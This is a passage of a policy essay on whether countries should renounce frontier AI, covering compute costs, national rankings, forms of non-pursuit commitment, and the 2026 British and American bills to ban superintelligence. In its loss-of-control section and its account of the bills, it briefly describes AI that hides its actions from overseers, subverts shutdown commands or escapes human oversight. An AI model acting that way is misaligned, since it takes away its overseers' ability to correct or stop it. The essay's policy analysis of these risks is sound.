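# Whether a country should forgo frontier AI: the proposal, the arguments and the place of frontier risk in national policy

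## Frontier AI and the countries that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, draft contracts, work through physics problems and operate a computer by itself for hours, unlike programs that do one job, such as reading X-rays or playing chess. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind it. A handful of companies build these systems, most of them in the United States and nearly all the rest in China. Some of them openly aim to build machines that would surpass people at almost everything.

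Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want their own country to commit to staying out of frontier AI development, or at least its last stage. Two bills from September 2026 would write such a commitment into law. Few countries could build a frontier model if they tried, so how much a country would give up by making the commitment depends heavily on which country it is.

### What building a frontier model takes

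The frontier systems of 2026 are large language models, most of which also handle images and operate other software. Each is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's input. Developers train the model by searching for good values of the weights, in two stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network guesses the next word or word-piece in many passages of text, and after each batch of guesses an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those guesses. Leading models process tens of trillions of word-pieces this way, in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the model for following instructions, reaching correct answers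 and finishing long tasks.

Training a model produces a file of weights. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or publish it for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight.

All of this requires compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Engineers often measure it in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialised chips, and a leading model could need millions by 2030, according to estimates in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. A government that can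 afford the chips may therefore still be unable to get them.

Cost is a separate barrier. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster used for it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. High costs support their case that mid-sized economies should pool their efforts, but spending since then gives little reason to think they exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To stay at the frontier after one successful run, a developer must also pay for failed experiments and for the next model. Most frontier developers rent their chips, and a few companies own most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft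 and Oracle, all US companies, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

These are the costs of leading. Staying somewhat behind the leaders costs less, and Abecassis and colleagues themselves cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to matching the best models for less money.

Talent is harder to count. Meta had chips and data, but in late 2025 it seemed to Abecassis and colleagues to be falling short of the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Researchers do move between countries, though, and in the same memo they count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017. Data limits builders less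 than one might expect because most of the text is public, and the expensive part is the material that companies pay experts to write and label.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do what people can do across the board. Nobody has settled how much of "what people can do" has to be in it. OpenAI's definition asks for a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which arguably takes in plumbing and nursing. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey that some 30 governments back, speaks of cognitive tasks only. Google DeepMind prefers a scale with several levels of AGI to a single line. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, sort the proposals by what the AI would have to match or beat people at:

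- research and development in AI itself;
- the desk work of science in general;
- all cognitive work, including the kind that depends on unwritten know-how;
- all work, physical work included.

They think AI may reach these milestones in roughly that order, so experts looking at the same machines could disagree for years about whether AGI had arrived. Agreement is harder still because current systems are better at some tasks than others. In an October comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 78% of the reasoning questions on one hard exam but 58% of the knowledge questions. A model like this could be covered by a threshold on reasoning but not by the same threshold on knowledge.

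Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. No such system exists, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Developers such as Meta Superintelligence Labs and Safe Superintelligence Inc. already use the word in their names, yet Negele and colleagues found its definitions even sparser and vaguer than those of AGI. "Greatly" and "nearly all" have no agreed measure. This vagueness is a bigger problem in law than in academic discussion, and the two bills supply their own legal definitions.

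Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files and its operators notice and switch it off, they are still in control. A criminal who uses an obedient model to break into a bank is misusing AI, which is a different danger. The worry about superintelligence is that a system much more capable than its overseers could keep them from noticing that it was acting against their intentions, or from stopping it once they noticed.

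### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

US companies lead in frontier AI, though which one comes first depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' main index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. On 18 November 2026 its top three places went to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The order among them means little, since Google had taken first place three weeks earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and had lost it by the middle of November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers,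 Google held the first three places in late November and Meta the fourth, a year after the doubts about Meta's researchers. The best Chinese model came 22nd there, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

China comes second, and it leads in open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models trail the frontier vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight release's score on an index that tracks progress over time and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, because the measure grows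 by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about the same figure.

Other measurements make the gap look wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that secret questions or answers made up most of it, and the gap between the best closed model and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. The company also swapped in harder tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase. Kimi K3.1 Pro still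 ranked first on one of the nine tests, which measures command-line work.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Companies also have unreleased models, and for that reason Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned that the American lead may be growing, eWeek reported in *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. "Some months behind" is a fair summary of the public record, but the true gap is more likely to be longer than shorter.

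The gap in compute is wider than the gap in test scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to the American chip designer Nvidia, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Analysts at Brookings, another Washington think tank, say China's AI industry works mainly on efficiency, wide adoption, and robots and other physical uses, partly because the government chose this and partly because the industry lacks chips and capital.

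The United States and China are far ahead of other countries. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China with 30. South Korea had five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. These counts come from a hand-picked list, so they are a rough guide. The gap in compute is similar. Germany, Japan and France once ranked high in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found them marginal in AI clusters by May 2025. Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and in late 2025 Negele and colleagues judged its companies to be 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

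### Three ways for a state to take part

A state can build its own AI model. In Switzerland, according to Mozilla, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. But no government backs any of the top-ranked models as the Swiss state backs that one. Companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025.

A state can also fund or host private builders, which is how the United States leads. Its companies train the models, mostly on American soil and under American law, so to give up frontier AI the government would have to forbid private firms to build it. Closing a government laboratory would have little effect. The European Union has chosen funding and plans five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 AI chips each. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters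 from the country where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions they track in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Neither a headquarters nor local activity by itself gives a government control over a firm. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so a British ban on frontier training would apply to its work in Britain but not to its parent's data centers in Iowa.

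Most states buy access to frontier AI rather than build it. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). A state can pay to use a closed model over the internet, which gives it nearly the best AI available for as long as the seller and the seller's government allow, or it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The downloaded model is some months behind the frontier, and its license may exclude some uses, but nobody can switch it off from abroad.

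Many of the countries that now have to decide what they want from AI are middle powers, meaning states with economic and diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan or India. Abecassis and colleagues call much the same group "bridge powers". These countries buy most of the AI they use, host some laboratories and data centers, and fund some models and supercomputers of their own. Trying to match the leaders without partners would strain any of them. If a middle power renounced frontier development, it would mostly be giving up an ambition, whereas the United States would be giving up an existing industry. A country could also give up one of building, funding, hosting or buying frontier AI and keep the others, so it would have to decide which to give up and why.

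## What exactly a country would be giving up: the kinds of commitment

Non-pursuit is a state's commitment not to develop, fund or permit on its territory AI above a stated level of capability. It covers all three because a state that promises only not to develop such AI can still pay a company to do it, and a state that also promises not to fund it can still let the company build with its own money. Most governments have never tried to build a frontier model, but this does not count as non-pursuit because they have made no promise and remain free to start.

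Two governments could both renounce advanced AI in these terms and give up very different things. They might renounce different levels of capability, bind different people, set different conditions and time limits, or act for different reasons.

### Which AI, and who must stay out of it

A ban on superintelligence is the narrowest commitment in the current debate, and it would take no existing product off the market. A wider commitment would cover every model above some threshold. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 1,000 people signed in March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Taken literally, that limit would now cover models far behind the frontier.

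*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would set the limit by training compute, because an inspector can count chips before a model exists but cannot yet test what the model will be able to do. But developers keep learning to do more with less compute, so a fixed limit would let through more capable models every year unless someone kept lowering it. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and an equivalent now costs about $73.

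A government could also give up only its own frontier AI projects, spending no public money on frontier AI but leaving private firms alone. Such a promise would not affect a company like Trellis Data, which has developed a language model with 220 billion parameters in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*. Trellis is not a frontier developer (it advertises 43rd place in a ranking it does not name), but the promise would not restrict a private frontier developer either.

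Proposals that aim to stop the technology bind everyone in the country, including the state. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would forbid states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let others in their jurisdiction work towards it, according to MIRI's *Summary*. If a law bound companies but exempted the army and the intelligence services, the state would have a monopoly on the technology and the country would not have given it up. British statutes do not normally bind the Crown, meaning the government itself, unless they do so expressly. ControlAI's draft of a British ban, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, includes a clause binding the Crown.

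### Conditions and time limits

A unilateral commitment binds a state whatever other states do. A conditional commitment takes effect, or lasts, only if named other states accept it too. Heads of leading companies tend to prefer conditional commitments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both remarks appear in the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that has not passed. Under these conditions, neither man has to act until others do. Leahy and Alfour want to solve that problem with agreements that take effect only after a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first.

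The British and American bills of September 2026 would both make unilateral commitments. Each would have the government seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. That diplomatic goal is easy to mistake for a condition, but neither sponsor proposes to delay the ban at home until other countries agree.

A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, ends when a stated condition is met. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause of at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have since called for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, as well as strong public support. This prohibition is therefore a moratorium, though perhaps a very long one. A country could also combine the two. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development,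 according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

A later legislature can repeal any domestic ban, even one called permanent. In practice, a permanent ban differs from a six-month pause because its opponents must find the votes to end it, whereas the pause lapses unless its supporters renew it. If a moratorium depends on a scientific consensus, whoever decides that the consensus exists has a great deal of power.

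### Danger or cost

Some people want their country to stay out of frontier AI because they think the technology is dangerous whoever builds it. Others think their country would spend a fortune and fail. The resulting policies can look identical for years.

A clear example of the argument from cost comes from Australia. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, on national security grounds, and lifted the restriction about three weeks later. Some Australians concluded that the country needed its own model. Shen (2026) disagreed in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, citing a forecast that a frontier training run would cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. She wrote that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland had all invested billions without producing a model comparable to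 the leading American or Chinese ones. She argued that Australia would do better to invest in areas where it has an advantage, such as critical minerals and data centers, and to press Washington to give allies priority access to American models.

Shen wants Australia to have the best models with the least delay, because they help to find malware and support troops. She does not argue that frontier AI is too dangerous to build, and she proposes no law against building it. She advises Australia to abstain from building it but does not ask it to commit to this, so her advice falls short of non-pursuit.

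If training a frontier model became cheap, a country that had stayed out because of the cost would have a reason to enter, but one that had stayed out because of the danger would not. The second country would have more to worry about, because many more governments and companies could build the models it feared.

Lower costs might still not let Australia catch up, however. If prices fell for everyone, the leading companies would probably spend the savings on bigger training runs, so Australia could afford to match last year's frontier but would still be behind. Merchant (2026) relies mostly on this point in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. She cites an estimate that frontier development costs around US$500 billion, far more than Shen's figure for a single run, but adds that the frontier keeps moving away. Even A$5 billion, she argues, would buy a model that lagged behind. It would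 be cheaper to import American models when Australia had access to them, and the lagging model would be too weak to replace them when it did not. For Merchant, then, cheap training would not be enough without a realistic chance of catching up.

Judgments of this kind can also go out of date quickly. Soon after Shen addressed the question, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister in the Australian government, said in the *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture* that most serious people would have denied a year earlier that Australia could compete in AI models, but that this judgment was becoming outdated. The best open-weight models now cost about a third as much as frontier models, and firms can adapt them to beat frontier systems at narrow tasks. Charlton was talking about adapting models, not training new ones from scratch, so he did not refute Shen. But he was reopening a question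 that cost had seemed to settle, and he was not prompted by new evidence about safety.

The argument from danger depends on different evidence. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. If researchers showed convincingly that people could control superintelligence, Browne's argument (2026) would lose its main premise, but Shen's would be unaffected. Browne also wants every government, including the US, to prohibit superintelligence, whereas Shen wants the US government to share its most powerful models sooner. It would therefore be a mistake to count Australia's abstention as support for a worldwide ban.

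The same reasoning is common in Canada. Dippel (2026), in *Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race*, notes that each frontier training run costs billions and argues that the government should concentrate on getting firms to use AI.

### Policies that resemble non-pursuit

Safety regulation sets conditions for building or selling AI, and a developer that meets them may go on to more capable systems. Under non-pursuit, a developer may not build systems beyond the set limit, however careful it is. Regulation can have the same effect if the regulator demands proof of safety that nobody knows how to give.

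Export controls limit what foreigners can get. When the US government restricted access to Fable and Mythos in June, American companies remained free to develop their successors. Refusing to use AI is also different from forgoing its development. In September, the chief AI officer of Australia's Department of Defence told a parliamentary hearing that the department is "very cautious" about AI tools that run abroad, because a foreign supplier could switch them off. A department with that concern may well want more AI development at home. A country could also ban frontier training and still use AI in every school and hospital. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI they already have.

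A data center moratorium comes closest to non-pursuit. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced one in similar terms, as a "reasonable pause" to the development of AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Their bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that provided for federal review of AI products before release, shared the gains with workers, protected household electricity bills and the environment, gave local communities a veto, and expressly ended the moratorium. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

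The bill does not limit what a model can do, so OpenAI could legally train a superintelligence in the data centers it already uses, if it found a way. A ban on superintelligence alone would let OpenAI build as many data centers as it liked, but not use them to train a superintelligence. Many of the moratorium's aims, such as lower electricity bills and union jobs, are unrelated to capability.

### Is a data center ban "unilateral disarmament"?

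ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence but opposes a ban on data centers. Leahy and Alfour defend this position by distinguishing superintelligence from its "precursors", which include compute and the AI systems now in use. Precursors have military, scientific and economic value, so a country that gives them up alone weakens itself and can only hope that its rivals will follow. For this reason, Leahy and Alfour call an American ban on new data centers a step of "unilateral disarmament". They think superintelligence is uncontrollable and threatens the country that builds it as much as any other. They therefore argue that a country loses nothing useful by giving up superintelligence and can safely do so alone, but that giving up precursors should wait for an international agreement.

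They are right that a data center ban would not reliably prevent superintelligence. Companies could improve their algorithms, use existing facilities or move abroad, and Chinese developers could continue their work. But an American ban on superintelligence could leave Chinese developers just as free to continue, and Leahy and Alfour accept that only a worldwide prohibition would remove the danger. The case for treating the two bans differently therefore depends on what a country would give up by adopting each one.

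"Disarmament" seems too strong a word for the Sanders bill. The United States would stop adding to its compute but keep what it has, which is several times as much as China has. That is closer to a freeze, though a long freeze would erode the American lead. The bill would also prohibit exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which would put pressure on every government that relies on American chips, including allies.

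The claim that a country gives up nothing by banning superintelligence depends on the premise that nobody could control a superintelligence. A reader who doubts that premise has no reason to accept the distinction. For example, a government that thought it had a one-in-three chance of controlling one might still judge the gamble insane, but by abstaining it would give up a possible advantage larger than any number of data centers could provide.

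A state that wants to stop short of superintelligence also faces a practical difficulty, because wherever it draws the line, the last systems before it will be extremely useful. ControlAI's own draft for Britain, for example, would make ministers issue rules to keep developers from materially improving AI at certain skills, including breaking into computer systems, and would make it a crime to work on AI that largely automates AI research. These provisions would apply whether or not any other country adopted them. Yet Leahy and Alfour themselves use the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos to illustrate how valuable precursors to superintelligence are. The draft would, however, leave existing systems in use and have ministers monitor compute without capping it, and Britain has a much smaller AI industry to lose than the United States. Still, a unilateral ban that followed this draft would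 mean giving up some benefits, and the loss would grow with every useful capability the rules covered.

### Hard cases

*A state bans frontier training but buys foreign frontier models.* This is compatible with non-pursuit if "fund" means paying for a development project. Every customer pays for development to some extent. Charlton estimates that Australians spend between A$5 billion and A$8 billion a year on AI, nearly all of it abroad, and that 40 to 50 cents of each dollar paid to a frontier company go to things like engineers, new models and returns to investors. If buying models counted as funding, almost no country could claim non-pursuit. Buying is consistent with abstaining because of cost, but a state that abstains because of danger would be helping to pay for development it considers dangerous. It would at least have to refuse to run a foreign system above its own threshold. ControlAI's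 draft likewise bans the deployment and operation of superintelligence as well as its development.

*A state hosts a foreign company's training run.* If the model is above the threshold, the state has broken the commitment by permitting its development, even if it owns none of the chips. Australia may soon host such runs. In September 2026 officials told a parliamentary inquiry that Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to train frontier models in the country, so that the government could gain "access and influence", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). The head of Australia's cyberintelligence agency suggested that the government could then require early access to test new models. Merchant thinks Australia should not build a frontier model, but she also wants it to host American training runs to gain bargaining power. If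 Australia followed all of her advice, it could still be further from non-pursuit than a country with no AI policy, because it would be hosting those runs.

*A state funds a model a year behind the frontier.* Some Australians want more than hosting. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that local companies and AI experts urged a Senate committee in October to support domestic AI from the ground up. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (The Strategist, 2026) proposes that the government take a stake in an Australian developer and become its main customer, without trying to match the leading developers. Whether this would breach a commitment depends on how the state has defined its threshold. If it has promised only to stay behind the frontier, it can fund the model indefinitely. But that limit rises whenever the leaders advance, and a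 state following a year behind them would reach superintelligence a year after they did. A commitment that responds to danger needs a threshold set at a fixed level of capability. The Australian model could start well below that level, but the government would have to stop paying for improvements before the model reached it.

*A state's citizens work in foreign laboratories.* Non-pursuit applies to territory, so a British engineer who moves to San Francisco does not put Britain in breach. ControlAI's draft likewise creates no offence for work done wholly abroad. An engineer who stayed in London and worked remotely for a San Francisco laboratory might be committing a crime under the draft if a substantial part of the project took place in Britain. States can choose a stricter rule, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to forbid their citizens to develop chemical weapons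 anywhere in the world.

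## Two bills that would ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced one in the US Congress on 23 September. Each would make building superintelligence a crime punishable by a long prison sentence, so the drafters had to define it precisely enough for a court, although no such system is known to exist. Neither bill is likely to pass soon, but anyone who drafts a later ban will face the same problem.

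### The British bill

ControlAI wrote its draft with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from that draft. The bill that Sobel introduced may differ in places, but the published quotations are very close. The definition of superintelligence in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The law firm's outline of the offences and the treaty duty also fits the draft.

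Its first clause lists three purposes: the government is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its "precursors", and make "demonstrable progress" towards an international ban.

Under the definition, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, so a court would not have to compare a machine's mind with a person's. The court would instead ask whether the state could still stop the system, which is close to asking about loss of control. However, nobody can directly observe whether a system has the ability to do these things until it does them.

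Most of the draft therefore deals with precursors, which come in three kinds:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs. The Home Secretary, Britain's interior minister, must name compute as one and may add others.
- *Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. There are four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it independently, with people playing at most a nominal part.
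- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one so far is automating AI research and development.

The draft contains no numerical threshold for any of these. An improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. Ministers may issue thresholds and test methods, but a court would weigh the results as evidence and would not be bound by them.

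Large suppliers of compute would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. All suppliers, not just large ones, would have to report any customer they suspect of using their chips to commit an offence, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding the four skills in training. Before imposing such precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each one reduces the risk.

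Inspectors could enter business premises, test an AI system and forbid the company to watch the tests, presumably so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law.

An individual who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the weights, code and hardware involved and, in most cases, order their destruction. Reckless development would be enough for a conviction, and intentional work on automating AI research would carry the same penalties.

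Someone can commit the crime of development well before anyone has a superintelligence. Work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as facilitating development, and good intentions are no defence. A British security firm that trained a model to find holes in its clients' networks for defensive purposes could therefore be committing the most serious offence in the bill if the model became materially better at breaking into systems by itself.

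ControlAI's draft contains at least one clear mistake. Clause 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the required precautions, but the penalty clause refers to 13(7), which requires ministers to review their own documents. Read literally, the bill sets no penalty for the offence. A parliamentary committee would surely fix this if the bill reached one.

The Home Secretary would also have to seek a worldwide ban, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months, and report to Parliament every year. The government would have to plan for a superintelligence appearing at home or abroad, and rehearse those plans twice a year. Planning for a foreign superintelligence is sensible, since a British ban could not prevent one.

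### The American bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, gives a two-part definition of superintelligence, and a system that meets either part would be illegal. The first part covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

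Reporters described the first part differently. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The article was for the Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. These differences matter. AI that matches people across the board is roughly what most researchers call AGI, so the summary's wording would ban AGI as well as superintelligence. "Most" domains is also a higher bar than "a broad range" of them.

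The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reported, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A president who disliked AI could easily prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty. A president who liked AI could fill them quickly and have the department write lenient rules.

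The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the loss of the legal right to exist. The bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

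### Would a model on sale today count?

Suppose one of these definitions were already law in December 2026, and a prosecutor brought a case over a leading model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Under the American summary's wording, the prosecutor would have a good chance. OpenAI released an earlier Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the legislation. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, a statement the prosecutor could cite as evidence.

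The defence would reply that the models are still uneven, and would ask which humans the law means. The leading models do better than the average adult at contract law, programming and physics, so by that standard they already exceed human performance over a broad range of tasks. They outperform the best specialists at far fewer. Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts specify which standard applies. Under a definition that used "exceeds" and "most domains", the prosecution's case would be weaker, though it would improve with every model release.

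The second part of the American definition seems safer for today's developers, since there is no public evidence that any model on sale could disempower humanity. But it also covers "undermining" the US government, which is a much lower standard, and a determined lawyer might argue that a capable propaganda tool meets it.

The British definition probably excludes current models, but less clearly than one might expect. In late November somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A tool that stopped such a department from working would make part of the government ineffective. The draft requires a system to act independently before it has a precursor skill, but the definition of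 superintelligence has no such requirement. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* did include one, defining superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

A court would probably read the draft as referring to what the system can do by itself, and would require more damage than an attack on one department would cause. Even so, restoring the word "autonomously" would help distinguish a superintelligence from a very good hacking tool. The more immediate problem for companies that train models in Britain would be that, if their next model were materially better at hacking, its developers could be committing a crime even though the previous model was legal.

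### Does the American bill ban today's AI?

In November, Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the American bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The argument rests on the bill's list of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, not on its definition of superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to break into computers.

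Schlangen pointed out that the sponsors attribute both abilities to today's models in their press release. He also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Schlangen wrote that people could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" needs no such qualification.

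Schlangen seems to be right, judging by the wording he quotes. The bill is supposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily. But if today's leading models have precursor traits, they fall under the permanent ban, and a company could not bring them back by obtaining a charter. Because the bill covers possession, anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits could be breaking the law by keeping it on a laptop.

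Sanders and Casar could reply that a ban has to apply early to work. If legislators waited until a system was unmistakably superintelligent, they might no longer be able to enforce the law against it. Schlangen complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done, but governments routinely ban things because they are dangerous. For example, it is illegal to keep nerve gas in a garage even if nobody has been hurt. The sponsors could add that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair an illegal model instead of destroying it.

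This argument supports banning some precursors, but it does not justify this list well. A chemist can test whether a flask contains nerve gas, whereas a claim that some trait "could lead to" superintelligence is a forecast, and experts disagree about such forecasts. Removing a banned trait from a model would also be difficult. A model that can automate AI research can do so largely because it is good at writing code and running experiments, which is much of what customers pay for. It is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to automate research and keep those skills.

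The British draft handles automated research better because it would prohibit the activity while leaving a company free to own a model capable of it. The offence applies to AI that has "material autonomy", meaning it shapes the goals or methods of the research without a person's approval before each important stage. A company could keep using a strong coding model in its laboratory if its staff approved the plans. However, approval can become a formality, particularly if the model writes the plans faster than anyone can read them.

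Casar may be moving in a similar direction. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that the next Congress should make a priority of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said the bill might attract Republican votes. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill. According to *Reason*, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

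### Counting operations instead

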